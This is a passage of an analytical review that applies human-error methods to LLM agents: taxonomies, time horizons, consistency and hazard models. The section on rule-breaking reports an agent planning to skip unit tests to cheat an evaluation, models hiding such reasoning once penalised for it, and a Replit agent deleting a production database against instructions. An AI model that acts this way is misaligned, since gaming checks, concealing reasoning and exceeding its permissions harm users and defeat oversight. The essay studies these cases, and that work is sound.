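Whether MAST's categories apply also depends on how engineers have arranged the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep a private context, and finds that three MAST modes, including step repetition and loss of the conversation history, have no counterpart in that setting. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out that several modes can't occur unless agents communicate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which agents seeking consensus anchored on a midpoint, which fits no single MAST mode cleanly. HFACS also suits some settings better than others, but an analyst applying it to a flight crew can usually assume that the crew members communicate.

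To get past the limits of any one taxonomy, Albayaydh and colleagues merged more than sixty error categories from 27 papers into six clusters: tool use, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and the validity of the measurements themselves. They argue that the clusters are sound because several of the papers had independently drawn similar distinctions. However, they built the clusters from those same papers, so some overlap was inevitable. The matching is also loose in places. For example, they match MAST's verification failures, in which agents don't check their work properly, partly to the cluster on measurement validity, which covers benchmarks that give misleading scores. A faulty benchmark can distort estimates of an agent's error rate, but it is not an error by the agent. Albayaydh and colleagues describe their work as a narrative review and accept that another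 team might draw the boundaries differently.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, classifies failures by how they escaped notice. The study covers 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, all of which went on for some time while the automated checks reported no problem. Wu first sorted the incidents by location but gave this up because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated parts of the system. The final scheme has five classes: quirks of the computing environment, wrong design assumptions, lost error messages, fabrication by a language model, and omitted operational steps or blind diagnostic tools.

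One of the fabrications began when a malformed character caused a request to fail. A logging fault put the error messages where the system expected notes from the user's knowledge base. A model told to find common themes in the notes then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. Wu argues that the model did what its training had prepared it to do and that the fault lay in the material it received. The most important fix was a single change that kept diagnostic messages out of the data. But a human analyst given a page of error codes would probably have asked what had gone wrong, so one could equally classify the incident as a failure of understanding.

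Wu classified the incidents together with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which also helped build the system, and doesn't report a measure of agreement between independent annotators. The classes therefore lack the kind of evidence that MAST has. But each incident has a full reconstruction of its causes, which a label on a benchmark run doesn't provide.

None of these counts is an error probability. *Ask Your Advisor*, for example, applies MAST only to failed runs, so its counts give each mode's share of the failures. Estimating an error probability requires examining successful runs too. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It divided 2,790 runs of research agents into segments, recorded what the agent was doing in each, and separately labelled each error with one of 18 faults. It found errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended in a correct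 answer. It also divided the number of errors at each stage by how often the stage occurred. The resulting error rate was relatively low for searching for information and much higher for making decisions and finalizing the answer.

### Slip or mistake?

Reason's scheme is difficult to apply to agents because it requires knowing the agent's plan. Suppose an agent should merge the newer of two customer records into the older one, but its tool request swaps the record numbers. The same request could be a slip or a mistake. If the agent had correctly identified the older record, it is a slip, and a program that compares each request with the plan could catch it. If the agent had misread the dates, it is a mistake, and the program would approve the request because it matches the agent's incorrect plan.

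Investigators of human error have a similar problem when they see only the result. Panko doubts that anyone can tell from a finished spreadsheet whether an error was rule-based or knowledge-based. Rasmussen could make such distinctions because he watched the electricians at work. The nearest equivalent for agents is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If the agent writes that record 4127 is the older one and then treats record 4172 as the older one in its request, "slip" seems the natural label.

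But a model's written reasoning does not always determine its action, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. People also give inaccurate accounts of why they acted, but an engineer can test an agent's account in a way that is impossible with a person. The engineer can return to the point just before the request, change the written plan and run the model from there many times. If the requests nearly always follow the altered plan, the plan probably governs the action, and the original mismatch was a slip. If the requests stay the same, the written plan is poor evidence of what went wrong. The test shows whether the plan caused the request, without establishing what the agent intended. It requires the full log, the exact model version and the settings, which Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep for investigators.

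When a person has a lapse, such as forgetting a step, the failure is in her memory. An agent may omit a step even though the instruction is still in its context, or because the scaffolding removed the instruction to save space. Recording both as "lapses" would lose this distinction. Repeating the instruction near the end of the context might help in the first case, but the second is an ordinary software fault in the surrounding program. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a category for failures in which the model's input lacks essential information.

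Rasmussen's levels are even harder to transfer. They depend on the difference between practised and deliberate activity, but a model's weights process familiar and unfamiliar requests in the same way. The nearest substitute may be how common a task is in the training text, since models often do better on common versions of a task. But this is a property of the task and the training data, so it doesn't show whether the model applied a rule or reasoned from general knowledge.

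### When an agent breaks a rule

Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that planned in its written reasoning to cheat an evaluation by skipping the unit tests, which are programs that check whether code works. If a programmer did this to meet a deadline, most people would call it a violation. Bellay and colleagues define an intentional error as a breach of policy through sabotage or deliberate neglect, which seems to cover it too.

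Skipping tests may not count as a violation when an agent does it, for two reasons. First, a violation needs a rule, and an agent's instructions may require the tests to pass without forbidding it to skip them. A programmer would know from working life that skipping them is cheating, but it is less clear which unwritten rules apply to an agent. Second, training may have rewarded the behaviour, since a model that is rewarded whenever the tests pass can also earn the reward by skipping them. Ezell and colleagues list feedback that specifies an undesirable goal among the system factors. Human violations can have similar origins, for instance when a manager praises speed and ignores missed checks. HFACS would cover the manager's part under supervision or organizational influences.

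In a safety analysis, an analyst can reasonably call an agent's behaviour a violation if the rule was in the context, the action broke it, and the record shows that the agent was working around it. The label doesn't imply guilt or awareness, but it affects the estimate of how often a second check will fail. A second check catches many slips because slips have no tendency to avoid it. An agent that works around a rule may work around the check too, so the analyst can't treat the two failures as independent. The wrong fix can also destroy the evidence of a violation, as in research cited by Ezell and colleagues, where penalizing models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it.

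An agent's error can be hard to classify even when it breaks an explicit rule. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a company founder's production database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent later reported that it had acted without permission. It might have lost track of the instruction (a lapse), wrongly judged that its command was harmless (a mistake), or disregarded the instruction (a violation). Its report doesn't establish which of these happened, because the agent produced it after the deletion, from a context that may already have contained the founder's complaint. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 695 incidents and avoids the problem by coding observable evidence instead of inferred intentions. It classifies the case as insufficient control, because the user had no way to enforce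 the restriction. Removing the agent's access to the live database would have prevented the deletion whether it was a lapse, a mistake or a violation.

### One failure under two schemes

Another of Wu's incidents shows how much the choice of taxonomy can affect the repair. After dealing with an alert, the agent wrote in a file named HEARTBEAT.md that the task was complete. If this reserved file contained any text, the surrounding system told the model to answer with a short acknowledgement code whenever nothing needed attention, and another component removed the code from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, the user received an empty reply to every message.

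Under Reason's scheme, the agent made a mistake. It saved the note where it meant to, so the execution was right, but the plan was wrong because the file was reserved. In Rasmussen's terms, the mistake was probably knowledge-based, since Wu describes the name as just a scratch filename to the agent. The obvious repair is to supply the missing knowledge by adding a line to the agent's instructions saying that the file is reserved.

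Wu instead classifies the incident under operational omissions and blind diagnostic tools, and the repair was to intercept any attempt by the model to write to a reserved file. The repair is convincing, but the label is less so, because nobody had skipped an operational step. The incident seems to fit at least as well under wrong design assumptions, since the system was designed on the assumption that the agent would never write to that file. Independent annotators might well have disagreed about the category.

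The schemes place the error in different locations. Reason's categories apply to the agent's act, while Wu's apply to the arrangement that let a harmless-looking note silence the whole system. Bellay and colleagues describe the same division in human safety work, between a "person approach" that corrects the individual and a "system approach" that changes the surroundings. They recommend the system approach for agents, while still improving the model. An incident record can include both the act and the arrangement. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), for instance, combines responsibility, failure type, workflow stage and agent capability in one taxonomy.

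A fault tree represents the two classifications as two events under an AND gate. The user gets empty replies only if the agent writes to the file and the system accepts the write. An added instruction makes the first event less likely, but the agent has to follow it every time, as does every later version of the model. Intercepting the write makes the second event less likely, and it works equally well whether the agent's write was a slip, a mistake or a deliberate choice.

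## Do agents' error rates depend on the task as operators' do?

In HEART, the analyst first estimates an error probability from the type of task. There are nine generic types, each with a nominal value and a range around it. The nominal value is 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed with no real idea of the consequences, 0.16 for a complex task that takes skill and understanding, 0.02 for a routine, well-practised task, and 0.0004 for one that is completely familiar and well designed.

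The analyst then adjusts this value for any of 38 error-producing conditions that apply. Each condition has a maximum multiplier E. The analyst judges what fraction P of the full effect is present and multiplies the nominal value by (E − 1) × P + 1. A shortage of time, for example, has a maximum multiplier of 11. If P is 0.4, the factor is 10 × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the routine task's error probability rises from 0.02 to 0.10.

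HEART assumes that tasks of one type are similar enough to share a baseline error rate. Agents' failure rates also differ a great deal between types of task, but an agent can fail at very different rates on tasks that look alike to a person.

### Failure rates by kind of work

The nearest thing to a HEART table for agents comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks at the company on their own. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives further figures from the same study. Subtracting the success rates from one gives these failure rates:

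| Kind of work | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 0.21 |
| Answering technical questions | 0.28 |
| Launching training runs | 0.65 |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 0.71 |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 0.75 |

The kind of work clearly matters, but analysts couldn't use these numbers the way they use HEART's. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warns that this selection may have changed as the models improved. The rates also go out of date quickly, whereas analysts still use HEART's values from the 1980s. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

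### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. This length measures a task's difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since an agent that succeeds usually works several times faster than a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

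probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo's forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). These two points give a b of about 0.81. The odds of failure are (t / h)^b, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

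*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the horizon measure, found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails, as well as tasks it usually completes, to find where a curve crosses 50%. METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* describes the larger set as nearly saturated. When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, a different result on one or two tasks can move the crossing point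 by many hours.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a time horizon of about one working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

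The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast agents improve than of how long a task a given agent can handle.

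### What a person's time leaves out

A time horizon can't replace a table of task types if task length is a poor guide to difficulty for an agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes. Difficulty did rise steadily over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that goes from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Many control-room actions take a few minutes, so human time may be a poor predictor of which ones an agent will get wrong.

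An agent's error rate can also vary greatly between tasks of similar length. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An analyst who assigned all these tasks an error probability of 0.5 would be badly wrong about roughly two thirds of them.

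How long a task takes people is also a different measure from how often they get it wrong. People may rarely make mistakes on a checklist that takes an hour, but often make them in a quick mental calculation. HEART's table describes how often people fail, while METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only. A rising failure rate on longer tasks therefore shows that agents have more trouble with work that takes people longer, but not that agents and people fail on the same tasks.

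The results also do not carry over easily to other settings. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar growth but different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. For example, the tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes, whereas a safety analysis is mostly concerned with tasks that do.

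OpenAI's figures suggest that the difference is large. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with the working week that Faisal reports for METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI's researchers choose the tasks and the work is much less tidy than METR's. But METR's newer tasks also suggest a large difference. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

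### Failures on easy tasks

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found that language models made more errors on questions that people expected to be harder, but still failed on some of the easiest. There was no level of difficulty below which users could rely on the answers. People usually assume that a colleague who does a difficult job well can do the easy ones too, but these results don't support the same assumption about language models.

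Newer models make far fewer mistakes overall, but they too do worse on harder tasks. In OpenAI's 2026 figures, agents failed more than twice as often at launching a training run as at answering a technical question, even though launching a run may seem no harder to a person.

METR doesn't try to measure the very low failure rates that would show whether newer models have a safe range of easy tasks. SPAR-H's default for diagnosis, one failure in 100, would correspond to a 99% horizon. If the curve for GPT-5 still held for very short tasks, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute, but Fithian's flat stretch is a good reason to doubt this extrapolation. Measuring the horizon directly would take many more tasks, most of them very short and almost all free of faults. If scoring mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

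### Two agents with the same success rate

An average of 90% can describe two very different agents. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that separates them. They call it outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = the mean over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

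Here p is the fraction of runs that succeed on a given task. The square equals one if the runs all succeed or all fail, and zero if half of them succeed. Agent A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and agent B scores 1.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
| Five successes in a row on a random task | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Success by majority of three independent runs | 0.972 | 0.90 |

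In the third row, agent A's figure is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Agent B completes a task five times in a row whenever it can do the task. In the last row, agent A needs at least two successes in three attempts. The probabilities of three successes (0.9³ = 0.729) and exactly two (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243) add up to 0.972. Repetition doesn't help agent B, because it fails the same tasks every time.

Agent A resembles a trained operator, whose occasional errors look random. A second attempt will usually succeed, and testing shows how often the agent will fail but not which attempts will fail. Agent B resembles software with a systematic fault. Its failures are easier to find because testing each task once reveals them all, and an engineer can then give the tasks it fails to someone else.

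The difference also changes what an entry in a HEART-style table means. An error probability of 0.10 means that agent A has a 10% chance of failing each time it attempts a task, but that agent B can't do 10% of the tasks. When an analyst applies agent B's figure to a particular task, it reflects only the analyst's uncertainty about whether agent B can do that task. If a plant needs the task every day, agent A will fail about once every ten days, while agent B will fail either every day or never.

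Real operators and agents are mixtures of the two. People who hold a wrong belief can repeat the same error, as they did in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment. METR's results for GPT-5 near its horizon give a rough estimate of an agent's outcome consistency. On two thirds of the tasks, all six runs had the same outcome, so each task contributes 1 to the average. On the remaining third, between one and five runs succeeded, so each task contributes between 0 and 0.44. Outcome consistency is therefore between about 0.67 and 0.81. An agent with an even chance on every task would score close to zero, so GPT-5 was nearer to agent B on these tasks. Six runs can slightly overstate consistency, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed in all six more than half the time.

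### Consistency in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues measured outcome consistency in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about 24 months from early 2024. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks at three levels, from simple lookup to coordinating several tools. τ-bench simulates customer service requests such as refunds and booking changes. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

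Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so that sampling would not cause differences between runs. The reasoning models had no adjustable temperature and ran with their default settings. Outcomes varied even at temperature zero. Small rounding differences, which depend on server load, can change a token and lead an agent to take different steps. GAIA's tasks also use the live web, which can change between runs.

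Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and agents that could complete a task often failed it on another run. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of solving a task. The agents tended to use the same kinds of actions on each run but in a different order, which makes it harder to analyze a task as a fixed sequence of steps.

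Rabanser and colleagues found that all the models they tested on GAIA became less accurate as the level rose. For most of them, consistency moved steadily in one direction, rather than being highest on both very easy tasks, where agents would always succeed, and very hard ones, where they would always fail. Some models became less consistent on harder tasks, while others became more consistent, probably because they failed every time. An analyst therefore can't assume that an agent behaves more erratically on a harder task, even if it fails more often.

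A high average success rate guarantees a high consistency score, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task scores at least 0.96, while one with a 50% chance on every task can score zero. Using only five runs per task also makes erratic agents appear more consistent than they are. Agent A would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64, because five successes out of five are common even at a true success rate of 90%.

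### Variable and systematic errors on longer tasks

If longer tasks mostly add random errors, running an agent again becomes a more useful safeguard as tasks grow. If they mostly add systematic errors, it becomes a less useful one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by splitting a model's error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes from run to run:

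error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a test that an agent passes with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to 1 − p, the probability of failure. Across a set of tests, error-incoherence is therefore the chance that a new, independent run will succeed on a test that a previous run failed. It is 0.9 for agent A and zero for agent B. An HRA analyst could read it as a measure of dependence between two attempts.

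Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions, general-knowledge questions and SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software and unit tests check the result. The share of variance in the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. The simple interpretation of this share applies to each unit test in SWE-bench, but only approximately to the multiple-choice questions, because the researchers used a measure based on answer probabilities for those.

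Long reasoning often means a hard question, so difficulty might explain the result. To check this, the researchers compared longer-than-median runs with shorter ones on the same question. The longer runs had a clearly higher share of variance, although accuracy was similar in both groups. This is good evidence that length is linked to variability apart from difficulty. It doesn't prove that length causes the variability, since a run may become long because it has gone off course.

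A more capable model isn't necessarily more predictable when it fails. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more variable on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy.

These results may be compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that some models become more consistent on harder tasks, because outcome consistency includes successes, while the variance share describes only errors. Suppose an agent's success rate on a task falls from 100% to 50%. Its consistency drops from 1 to 0, and half of its failures would succeed on another attempt. If its success rate then falls to 10%, consistency rises to 0.64, but only a tenth of its failures would succeed on another attempt. The two studies also define harder tasks differently,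 one by GAIA's levels and the other by how long the model itself works.

Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, and they say that systematic error (bias) could dominate where training has rewarded the wrong goal. Their models date from 2025, so the exact shares of bias and variance may no longer hold. The effect of averaging repeated answers doesn't depend on the model, however. When they averaged answers to science questions from several o4-mini runs, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs and bias stayed the same.

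Voting can also lower the success rate on hard tasks. If each independent run has a 30% chance of success, the majority of three succeeds only 22% of the time. An agent that takes real actions may not get three attempts, because it often can't restore the original state. A customer-service agent can draft three replies and compare them, but once it has refunded the wrong customer, a second run starts from an account the first has already changed.

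## Do agents tire?

An operator who watches a quiet control panel for a long time gets worse at it, and human reliability analysis (HRA) methods allow for this. Bellay and colleagues treat a task that needs more context than the agent can process as the counterpart of human fatigue. Breaks and shift limits will help an agent only if this kind of overload behaves like fatigue.

### Fatigue in people

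Psychologists call the loss of performance during a long watch the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which target detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes on a monotonous task. An operator who starts by catching 95 signals in 100 would then catch about 80 and miss four times as many as before. The decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. It comes sooner on harder tasks.

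Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in vigilance over time one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but after more than 75 years psychologists still disagree about its cause. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes one argument that people mostly keep the ability to tell a signal from noise but become more reluctant to report one because their motivation and effort change. An operator might see a flickering gauge as well as before but wait for a clearer sign before raising the alarm.

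Lack of sleep and night work also make human operators more prone to error. *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997) found that people awake for 17 hours did about as badly on a hand-eye coordination test as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. *Shift work, safety and productivity* (Folkard and Tucker, 2003) put the risk of accidents and injuries about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts.

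SPAR-H covers fatigue under fitness for duty, together with illness, drugs and personal problems. The manual multiplies the error probability by 1 for a fit operator and by 5 for a degraded one, and treats an unfit operator as certain to fail. For an operator rated as degraded by fatigue, the probability of a diagnosis error therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The worksheet has no entry for hours on watch, so the analyst has to judge when an operator counts as degraded.

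### What changes while an agent works

A model's weights stay the same however long it runs. If a program starts a new session for every gauge reading, the model checks the ten-thousandth reading the same way it checked the first. Nothing carries over from one session to the next unless the program saves it and puts it back into the context.

Within a session, though, the context grows. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect of this growth with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group of models, had made a mistake in more than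 half of its attempts by turn 15. With a constant 1% chance of error per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

The error rate also rose from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues scored only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so one wrong total did not make all the later ones count as errors. The rise might have come from the longer context or from the errors in it. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain either no errors or a chosen share of them, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

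Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect. But every increase in the share of errors in the history made the next answer less accurate, and this affected the large models too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Models are trained to continue text plausibly, and another mistake is a plausible continuation of a history full of them.

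One of the large models performed almost as well at turn 100 as at turn 1 when its earlier turns contained no errors, but it performed worse after the same number of turns when they contained many. In human reliability analysis (HRA), this would count as dependence between errors rather than fatigue, because an operator can be tired after an eight-hour shift without having made a mistake. An analyst who estimated the model's error rate from session length alone would miss the effect of its earlier errors.

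### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Agents can also get worse over the course of a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or querying a database, into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the pieces. Performance fell even though a model that guessed wrong early could try again, and the conversation ended as soon as it gave a right answer.

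Most of the loss was in reliability. The best results for a given instruction fell only a little, but the gap between the best and worst results grew a lot. Models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions, offer a complete solution too early, and keep relying on it after later information contradicted it.

Performance fell even in conversations of two turns, which is too soon for anything like fatigue. The model seems more like an operator who starts work with half a briefing and doesn't revise the plan when the rest arrives. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also attribute the drop to a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. They report a method that greatly reduces the drop in a range of models.

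### Newer models

Reasoning models handle the running total much better. When Sinha and colleagues switched on thinking in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 no longer depended on the earlier answers, even when all of them were wrong. One possible reason is that these models were rewarded in training for right answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue the text as it stands. Another is that the program deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer to their old answers.

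Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add four numbers at once, but its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each addition fails independently, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 additions, a tenth of SPAR-H's default error rate for a simple action.

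Adding numbers is much simpler than most agents' work. A model can ignore its earlier answers when it can recalculate the total from the words, but an agent merging customer records has to know which ones it has already merged. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including GAIA, but Hägele and colleagues found similar accuracy in long and short runs on the same question. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, but the size of the effect in the newest ones is unknown.

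### Ord's constant-hazard model

METR's data may seem to show fatigue on a larger scale, because agents fail more often on longer tasks. But an agent that never tired would do so too, since a longer task has more places to go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, modelled such an agent. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute for an agent that has not failed yet, where a minute means a minute of the time a person would need. If the hazard is constant,

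probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

Setting 2^(−t/h) equal to 0.8 gives t = 0.322 × h, so the formula also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured value was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

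Claude Opus 4.5 fits much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) on METR's original set of tasks. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 0.322 × 289 = 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27. A constant hazard implies that the agent fails 6% of 27-minute tasks, but on METR's curve it fails 20% of them. The confidence interval for the 50% horizon was very wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, but even the lower end predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes.

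Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks than the formula predicts, as if the risk of failure were highest at the start. Fatigue would have the opposite effect. An agent that started fresh and got worse would fail less often on short tasks than the formula predicts, and its 80% horizon would be longer than 93 minutes.

A mix of easy and hard tasks gives the same result even if the agent doesn't get safer as it works. Suppose that the hazard is constant within each task, and that at every task length, 70% of tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and 30% are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes.

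| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Constant hazard, h = 289 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 289 minutes | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This invented mix of easy and hard tasks reproduces both measured horizons. Most failures on short tasks come from the hard group. When tasks reach 289 minutes, the agent has no chance on the hard ones, so its overall success rate depends only on the easy ones.

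Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote, but he gave up the constant-hazard model in February 2026 for a different reason. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis that fitted a curve with an extra parameter k, which is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 for a falling one and above 1 for a rising one. The value of k was around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, which would mean that people's hazard falls even faster. Since people do tire, a k below 1 is weak evidence that agents don't. The choice of curve also matters a great deal at low error rates. Ord notes that this curve fits the data about as well as METR's but gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long.

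Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that no such curve can settle the question by itself. If the 80% horizon on a METR-type curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is less than a tenth of the 50% horizon.

Repeated runs give more evidence on whether agents tire. If the hazard is constant, an agent should succeed twice on a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task, because both require two hours without a failure. If the agent tires, it should succeed on both one-hour runs more often, because the second starts fresh. On METR's original tasks, Zhao found that all five leading models, including Opus 4.5, succeeded on pairs of runs more often than they would under a constant hazard. On the enlarged set, the same was true of three of the five leading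 models that Zhao could test with runs from separate batches. When Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with people, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten leading models.

This is the best sign of something like fatigue in METR's data, but it depends on a two-hour task being like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If longer tasks are also harder per minute, pairs of short runs will do better than single long runs even if the agent doesn't change. The same happens if the agent always solves some tasks of a given length and never solves others, much as GPT-5 did near its horizon. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues' running-total task does this, so it is better evidence about what happens within a task, though only for a very simple one.

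### Breaks, handovers and shorter tasks

A break does not improve an agent's performance. If a program pauses the agent for an hour and then resumes with the same context, the model computes the same probabilities for the next token as it would have without the pause. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study of air traffic controllers, lists countermeasures including caffeine, meditation and sports, which also have no equivalent for an agent.

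Sinha and colleagues found that clearing earlier turns from the context reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning, while asking the models to check their own answers didn't fully solve it. But a reset is closer to replacing an operator with a colleague who has just arrived than to giving the operator a night's sleep. An operator who has slept is more alert and still remembers the day before, while an agent with an empty context has lost everything it had learned about the job along with its errors.

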